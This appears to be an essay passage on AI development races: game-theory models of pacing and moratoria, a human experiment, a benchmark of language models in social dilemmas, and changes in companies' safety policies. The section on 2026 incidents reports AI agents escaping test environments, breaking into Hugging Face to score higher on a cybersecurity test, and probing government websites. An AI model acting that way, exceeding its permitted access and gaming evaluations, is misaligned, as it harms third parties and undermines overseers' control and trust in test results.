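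Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails whatever the delay, and at or above the upper cutoff it can survive any delay. In between, there is a maximum delay that it can survive. With α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and a 15 per cent discount rate, the formulas give these limits:

| Annual hazard | Longest delay that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 10% | 5 years 9 months |

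With these numbers, a few months of secrecy would make pacing fail only if the hazard were barely high enough to support it. Fiercer competition makes secrecy more damaging. If α is 1.1 and β is 1.0, the limit at a 10 per cent hazard falls from nearly six years to about ten months.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, follow their research. Public knowledge of capabilities could make a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but firms that can keep adjusting their speed can use the same information to reward restraint.

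Even then, more openness is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a related model in which a firm that stops can never restart, and danger comes from developing new technology, not from having it. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gain from going further, both stop. They stop no earlier than a monopolist would, and no later than a firm that kept wrongly believing its rival was about to quit. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, each firm may keep racing forever because the other does, and disaster is then certain.

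Trust matters too, because a firm may suspect that its rival is the type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, faster detection can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, which eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop at once. It returns only when detection becomes faster still.

Gan considers the opposite extreme from secrecy, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research advances everyone's frontier, so each bears all the hazard it adds. Companies slow to the pace a common rule would set, and the 18-month race in Gan's main example takes 69 months. Real open-source releases fall well short of this because they come late and companies keep some research private. Published findings also reach foreign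 rivals.

### When states would choose a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that two self-interested states could both choose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at virtually all economically relevant mental work. In their model, each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. A pausing state that wins does so safely. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and −C if there is a catastrophe. In the harshest case, its payoff is 0 if its rival wins safely.

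For two equally capable states, the model's main example gives the following chances:

| | A's chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50% | 0% |
| A races, B pauses | 82% | 12% |
| A pauses, B races | 18% | 12% |
| Both race | 50% | 15% |

If B pauses, racing raises A's chance of winning by 32 percentage points, which is worth the risk unless C is above about 1.6. If B races, pausing lowers A's chance of winning by 32 points and the risk of catastrophe by less than three, so A will pause only if C is above about 8.9. Both states therefore race when C is below 1.6 and pause when it is above 8.9. Between those values, both pausing and both racing are stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

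Changing one assumption at a time moves these thresholds considerably:

| | C above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Twice as much uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Uncertainty helps because it makes the result depend more on chance, so cutting safety gives less of an advantage. With a 5 per cent risk, racing also adds less speed, which is why the two thresholds move in opposite directions.

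A large gap in capability creates a different problem. Suppose one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. Once C passes about 1.4, this stronger state pauses whatever its rival does, but the weaker state keeps racing until C passes about 3.6. Between those values, the stronger state pauses while the weaker one races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Above 3.6, both pause, and no other outcome is stable. So a clear lead could make a moratorium more secure than parity does, as long as even the weaker state fears catastrophe enough.

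Two equal rivals would both pause if their governments accepted the 15 per cent figure and thought extinction at least nine times as bad as winning was good. Roussel and colleagues get this seemingly low threshold by assuming that pausing removes all the danger, and in their formulas one of the two states always wins. Their moratorium is therefore closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a lasting ban. A state that doubted whether any amount of care could make superintelligence safe would face a different choice.

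Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite public statements by researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks and the creation of national safety institutes. This is decent evidence of concern, but it doesn't show that any government would give up an expected advantage. Choi and colleagues point to movement in the other direction, including the American administration's aim to "remove red tape and burdensome regulation" and Europe's move to delay parts of its AI Act. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that self-interest isn't enough for a moratorium if neither side can verify what the other is doing.

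### Releasing too early and waiting too long

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms rush or hold back depending partly on how much each can learn from testing its own product and how much from watching its rival's.

In the following example, a firm with the whole market earns 1 in each of two periods if its product is safe, but pays 1 in liability if the product is unsafe. A firm that releases a safe product in the first period keeps 70 per cent of the market if its rival follows later. The two firms' products use the same technology, so they are either both safe or both unsafe. The figures are each firm's expected profits.

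| | Both wait | Firm releases early alone | Firm waits, rival releases early | Both release early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% chance of being unsafe, tests catch every fault | 0.240 | 0.296 | 0.144 | 0.220 |
| 62% chance of being unsafe, tests catch 75% | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.114 | 0.070 |

With perfect tests, both firms would do best if they both waited a period to find out whether the product is safe, and each would earn 0.240. But a firm that releases while its rival waits earns 0.296, and the rival gets only 0.144. Both therefore release a product that is more likely to be unsafe than safe, and each earns 0.220.

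With weaker tests, an early release provides information that the tests can't. A firm that releases alone takes the whole risk and expects a payoff of 0.026, while its rival watches and expects 0.114. Neither wants to go first, so both wait and earn 0.054, although they would earn 0.070 each if both released.

Firms can also rush because they expect their rivals to. If a product has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe and tests are perfect, neither firm gains by releasing alone. But if each expects the other to release, both do, partly because they then share the early losses. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the "fear of missing out". When tests are good, firms with similar technology are more likely to rush, because a firm whose product proves safe will probably face a rival whose product is also safe, which makes a head start worth more.

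This waiting is excessive only from the firms' point of view. When an unsafe product would harm society far more than it would harm the firms, and the two periods count about equally, Choi and colleagues find that it is best overall if neither firm releases early. Waiting then loses the firms money but protects everyone else. Choi and colleagues recommend raising liability in line with the harm to society. They also recommend reducing the advantage of being first, because even if the firms together bore the right share of the damage, a firm could still gain by getting ahead of its rival.

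### How people played

Few experiments have tested how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired online participants, who each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and if they tied, they split the prize.

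A winning or tied player who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out their earnings. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. But the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and general attitude to risk did not predict choices. The researchers later added the 10 per cent group to test a prediction that differences would be larger at low risk.

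The payoffs may help explain why even a 90 per cent maximum risk didn't deter people. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect 27 units when the maximum risk is 60 per cent and only 7 when it is 90 per cent. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once, against a rival who never does, wins the whole prize and can expect 103 units at the 60 per cent maximum and 99 at the 90 per cent maximum, so the higher risk barely reduces the expected payoff from a single unsafe choice.

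Theory had given some reason to expect a difference between the groups. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) describes a range of risks in which all developers would be better off if everyone behaved safely, but unsafe behaviour spreads because it earns more. In the paper's model of a short race, this range runs from 33 to 78 per cent when unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. A risk of 60 per cent falls within the range. At 90 per cent, which is above it, safe behaviour should spread by itself. In the paper's simulations, unsafe behaviour was also less common when a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few.

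After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that participants responded to their opponent's last move. For a participant who was tied in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, players further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant when the analysis included each player's first move (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

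Every participant had a rival and the rules of competition never changed, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful than they would have been alone. People may have copied an opponent's Unsafe move because they feared losing, but they may also have been retaliating or imitating. Both players' earlier moves influence later ones, so the pattern doesn't establish cause and effect either. The experiment also didn't test how willing people are to endanger others in order to win, because a player who chose Unsafe risked only their own winnings. In the race models, a catastrophe harms careful and careless developers alike.

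### How language models chose

AI systems may increasingly advise on such decisions or make some of them. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 invented scenarios, each based on one of six standard games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

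The main test paired each model with itself. On average, the two sides reached the highest combined payoff 61 per cent of the time. Three of the games resemble situations that rival developers could face: the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. In chicken, each side wants the other to back down, but the worst outcome comes if neither does. In a stag hunt, both sides do best by cooperating, but a side that cooperates alone does badly.

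| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 88% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

More capable models did not cooperate more, and scores varied very widely between developers. All of these models are older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems would do. The scores are better evidence that a model's readiness to race depends on how its developer trained it, since every model faced the same incentives.

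The models' choices also depended on how the games were presented. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of results with the highest combined payoff fell by about 11 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When they removed the stories and left only the numbers, models chose the self-interested option in 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. A government that asked for advice in game-theory terms might therefore get a more aggressive answer than one that described the same situation in ordinary words.

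These were single decisions, with no chance to watch a rival and respond, so they don't test the conditional restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe. Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the scenarios. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best joint results by 31 percentage points. Promises were less reliable. In chicken, both sides refused to back down in 6 per cent of cases without help, but in 26 per cent when they could exchange messages and 38 per cent when they could sign contracts. Models that expected the other side to back down often refused to do so themselves.

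## Commercial competition and the conduct of AI companies

The documented conduct of AI companies offers mixed evidence that competition erodes safety. Since 2025, the two best-known developers have made the commitments in their safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do, which supports the claim. But in 2026, after its AI agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI twice stopped training advanced models without waiting for its competitors to do the same, which complicates it.

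### How rivalry reaches a safety decision

Competitive pressure can come through investors, because a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars has to persuade them that it will remain among the leaders. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion. Two months earlier, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had put off the company's listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Altman may have expected those decisions to be harder under scrutiny from public shareholders.

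Competition can also reduce the time for testing. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. By then, OpenAI was improving its models more often and had built automated tests to keep up. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

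Managers may also discount warnings. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon thought both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Coxon said of Anthropic's reasoning, "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (City AM, *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*). In Tan's race model, developers who trust themselves more than they trust their rivals have the most reason to rush.

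All this is fairly good evidence that the companies are hurrying, but weaker evidence that competition is the cause. A monopolist might also shorten its tests because it was impatient for profit or thought the danger was slight. The written policies are better evidence of the cause because the companies name their rivals as a reason.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for handling models that could cause severe harm. The version announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capability, meaning it could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Models with "Critical" capability, meaning they could open up unprecedented new routes to severe harm, need adequate safeguards during development as well.

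OpenAI added that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

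Anthropic already had a similar clause. In 2023 its policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI added its clause six months later, though it may have been responding to the same pressure rather than copying Anthropic.

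The condition about overall risk is the weak point. Once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may add little to the danger, so a company can meet this condition most easily when the situation is already bad. But a company that keeps to the clause can never become the least careful developer, and if every developer adopted and obeyed it, nobody could trigger it. So the clause can't start a race to the bottom by itself, but it allows companies to lower their standards partway in response to one careless competitor.

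Adopting the clause did not lower any safeguard. The changes OpenAI announced in August 2026 made its practice stricter.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they didn't. It removed that promise in the third version of the policy, dated 24 February 2026.

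Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. The company gave up the promise because of pressure it expected, before it faced a case where the promise would have forced it to stop.

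Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post the same day:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One developer might be unable to meet the requirements for future models. The research organisation RAND considers its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

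The last of these reasons also depends partly on competition. A developer without competitors could wait until it was able to protect its model from foreign spies. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, weakened its commitments about future models. It changed protection against theft by state-backed hackers from a commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped a commitment that, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, it would explain how it had made the risks acceptable.

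In place of the general promise, Anthropic made three that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they are safe | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their precautions |
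| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, the case most race models warn about, so Anthropic makes no commitment to delay in that situation. The term "highly capable" also sets a high bar, roughly a model that could fit two years of AI progress at the recent pace into one year.

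Conditional restraint can hold in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if rivals know that the condition will be met. Anthropic, however, concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to see it more favourably. They point out that the escape clause had always made the promise conditional, and doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. They think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it is going ahead, including with some models it uses only internally.

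Their criticisms are still substantial. A promise to pause made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. Anthropic now largely judges its own progress, because the policy requires outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

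A harsher attack came the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. It also says Anthropic used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center also says Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, including safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

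"Quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic announced and explained the February change in public. Its conduct does contradict its warnings, but that doesn't establish bad faith, since a company that sincerely believed its rivals were more dangerous would also race. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, criticizes that belief, warning of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

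Rivals have followed Anthropic before. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, and eleven other companies had them by early 2026. Anthropic had hoped for this "race to the top". Williams and Freund feared that Anthropic's retreat would spread in the same way. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported a wider retreat, though the timing doesn't show that Anthropic caused it.

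Anthropic's withdrawal of its most demanding safety promise is probably the best documentary evidence that competition weakens safety commitments, because the company had made safety central to its reputation and named competition as the main reason for the change. The withdrawal is weaker evidence about conduct, since Anthropic did not remove an existing safeguard or release a model that the old policy had clearly forbidden.

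### Asking for help to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list of signatories made that day showed 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta.

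The signatories warn that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They say companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on their own, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting a common pace.

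OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' open letter, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so endorsing it committed the companies to nothing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many signatories did not want a pause, only the option of one. The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed among themselves.

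So many insiders described the pressure in the same terms that it is hard to dismiss as an outsider's theory. But the belief that nobody can slow down alone is also convenient for a company, because it excuses the company from trying. Askell and colleagues gave a related warning in 2019 that treating companies as driven purely by profit can be self-fulfilling. If every developer assumes that the others will never hold back, none of them will test that assumption.

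### OpenAI stops, twice

OpenAI did slow down unilaterally that summer. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it paused the use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules.

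On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that for two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

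These measures were costly, but OpenAI may have lost little ground. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September the company had launched GPT-6 Astra and, because demand was so strong, had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Altman had also talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established".

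The second stop followed an escape on 20 September. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, an agent assigned to look up information found a gap in its test environment's filtering and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. The company suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models but kept its public products online. It also decided not to restart the training run in which the escape had happened.

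OpenAI announced this pause in training on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. It told Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later reported that training resumed on 1 October, after the company had cut off frontier training from the live internet. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September, which makes it 11 days long, but Condon reported that the company decided to stop only on 25 September, six days before training resumed.

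There is no sign that Google, Meta or xAI also paused. Anthropic made some changes, but it was responding to its own incidents, in which its models escaped from test environments run by outside partners. The Beijing newspaper reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the set-up of some training environments and suspended non-essential training. No other report describes these measures.

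OpenAI's conduct is evidence against the view that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible, because the company gave up some speed before it had any assurance that others would. Its 2025 policy had required adequate safeguards during the development of Critical models, so the August measures also suggest that a written commitment can hold under competitive pressure. But the two announced stops lasted less than four weeks in total, and both followed embarrassing failures. They are poor evidence that a company could sustain a year-long pause, or that it would stop because of a danger that had not yet been in the news.

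### An accord without a speed limit

By September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI had asked the companies to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). On 29 September, the White House obtained a voluntary agreement from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

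1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the whole arrangement.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and the six companies did not agree to limit how fast they develop AI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police themselves, while Amodei called it only "a start".

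The accord could still ease the competitive problem a little. If all six companies pay for audits, none gains an advantage by skipping them, and an outside auditor might later verify a slowdown. But a company that suspects a rival of cheating has only the rival's reputation to rely on, and developers outside the agreement, including all Chinese developers, have made no commitments.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further and proposed that developers agree on limits, revised over time, to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

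Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure for such a limit. Perplexity captures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about what comes next is, on average, about the same as in a choice among ten equally likely options.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which gave Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. Companies that had agreed to stop competing on text prediction would then have a strong reason to compete harder on carrying out tasks.

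Neither side has slowed down under this proposal, and it is too recent to know whether other developers will join. Anthropic did give up a little secrecy by publishing its figures. Rivals that want to coordinate their pace need to see each other's progress, so even an imperfect shared measure would be useful.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Critics attribute AI companies' calls for restraint to self-interest. A company that is ahead benefits from rules that keep everyone in their current position, and a company with thousands of employees can afford audits that would ruin a small one. Restrictions based on dangerous capabilities would most hurt developers who publish their models for anyone to download. The French developer Mistral, which publishes many of its models, told Axios that "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" was itself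 a risk.

Anthropic's lobbying has added to the suspicion. The MisAnthropic signatories accuse it of seeking "self-serving regulation", while the Center for AI Safety complains that it weakened safety bills. These complaints could both be true of a federal law that imposed some duties on the industry but cancelled stricter state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged a leaked draft bill of Anthropic's "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

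Amodei's published proposals leave some room for small developers. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, but only for models trained above a certain amount of computing power. The government could block a release on four grounds: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The essay also calls for protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's scaling policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary costs. A well-funded newcomer trying to catch up with the leaders would still have to train models above the computing threshold, and those models would need testing.

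The theory that incumbents seek slowdowns to protect themselves explains calls for common rules better than it explains OpenAI's pauses, which restrained only OpenAI. It also doesn't settle whether the danger is real. A market leader can profit from a rule that makes everyone safer, and in several race models, having fewer competitors reduces risk. The suspicion is a good reason to examine who writes a slowdown agreement and who can enter the market under it. It would be much stronger if a leading company supported limits on its rivals while seeking exemptions for itself.

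### What aviation had that AI lacks

Competition doesn't generally destroy safety. Boeing and Airbus have competed for the same customers for decades, yet flying has become extremely safe. Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) looked for a race to the bottom in the aviation industry's use of AI and found companies adopting it slowly and cautiously. Hunt attributed much of this to demanding safety standards and the difficulty of showing that an opaque, learning system meets them. These standards reduce the incentive to rush, because a manufacturer gains nothing by being first with a system it can't get certified.

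The Boeing 737 MAX is a counter-example. Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient rival, the A320neo, in 2010, and Boeing responded the following year with an update of its 737. The update's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. It had promised one large customer, Southwest, a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

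The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, among other causes. It also found that the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated too much of its oversight to Boeing. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

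Here competition helped to keep a danger in place, even though the industry had a regulator and an excellent safety record. But after the second crash regulators grounded the fleet worldwide, and American airlines could not fly it again for about 20 months. Boeing lost billions of dollars by trying to save time. Competition seems to have weakened aviation's defences without destroying them, which is closer to the weak form of the claim than the strong one.

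AI shares some of the conditions that made this correction possible, but only in part.

Unlike an airliner crash, some AI accidents may become public only if the developer is willing to look for them and admit to them. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's own testing. But in Anthropic's cases, according to the Beijing newspaper, two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. OpenAI and Anthropic both looked for and disclosed accidents in 2026, but a company under more pressure might not.

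**Liability.** Airlines and manufacturers expect to pay when passengers die. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that it was uncertain who would be liable when an autonomous system harmed the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that by November 2026, AI companies were facing lawsuits over loss of control. The threat of liability has therefore become more real, though a company still can't pay more than it owns.

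Amodei wants an agency for AI modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, but the White House accord does not create one. The American government has still intervened. In the summer of 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another, though Nolan reports that it acted with few rules and little transparency. Without a written standard, companies can't plan for these interventions, and the government can choose not to block a model.

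Airline passengers are among those harmed when an aircraft fails. They can't judge aviation software, as Askell and colleagues observe, but they can refuse to fly with an airline that has had a crash. Many of the people an AI system could harm never bought or used it, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Hugging Face, for example, was harmed by a test that OpenAI was running on its own models. Even in aviation, customers did not always push for safety, since the airlines' wish to avoid training costs helped to shape the 737 MAX.

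Aviation also became safe because the industry investigated a long series of crashes and prevented most from being repeated. This method works only if accidents are small enough for the industry and its passengers as a group to survive. Amodei accepts that the comparison with aircraft may soon stop being accurate, and that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble nuclear materials. If the first serious failure of such a system could kill millions, developers would need to learn from smaller incidents, such as those of 2026, to prevent it.

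## Military rivalry and the demand for speed

Regulators could ground the Boeing 737 MAX because airlines had to obey them. Nobody has that kind of power over the United States or China, so each has to see to its own defence. This can lead to what the political scientist John Herz called the security dilemma in 1950. One state arms to protect itself, and its neighbour arms too because it can't be sure that protection is all the first state wants. Both end up with more weapons and no more security, even if neither meant to attack.

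Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), explained that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell a rival's defensive weapons from offensive ones. The second condition applies to AI, since a model that can plan deliveries for a supermarket can probably help plan them for an invasion. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), warn that two governments may therefore disagree about which is ahead and go to war, each expecting to win.

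Experts disagree about whether AI favours attackers. Some expect it to help a state find its enemy's submarines or invent biological weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could stop an attacker from disarming a nuclear power, even if the attacker used superintelligence.

### Pressing for the most capable system

The security dilemma could hasten dangerous AI in two ways. Governments may push for the most capable systems before anyone knows how to control them, and commanders may hand decisions to machines because the enemy's machines are faster. The first route depends on several steps, any of which might not happen.

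| Step | What could break it |
|---|---|
| A government believes that the first state with superintelligence could dominate the others | Nuclear deterrence may survive, or rivals may soon copy the system |
| It believes that a rival is trying to get there first | The rival may have other aims, and inspections could confirm this |
| It speeds up at the expense of safety | A state with a long lead could afford to slow down |
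| The rival responds by racing or attacking | The rival may doubt the technology's importance, or prefer a deal |
| Somebody loses control of an AI system, or the two sides fight a major war | The system may prove controllable, and nuclear powers have strong reasons to avoid war |

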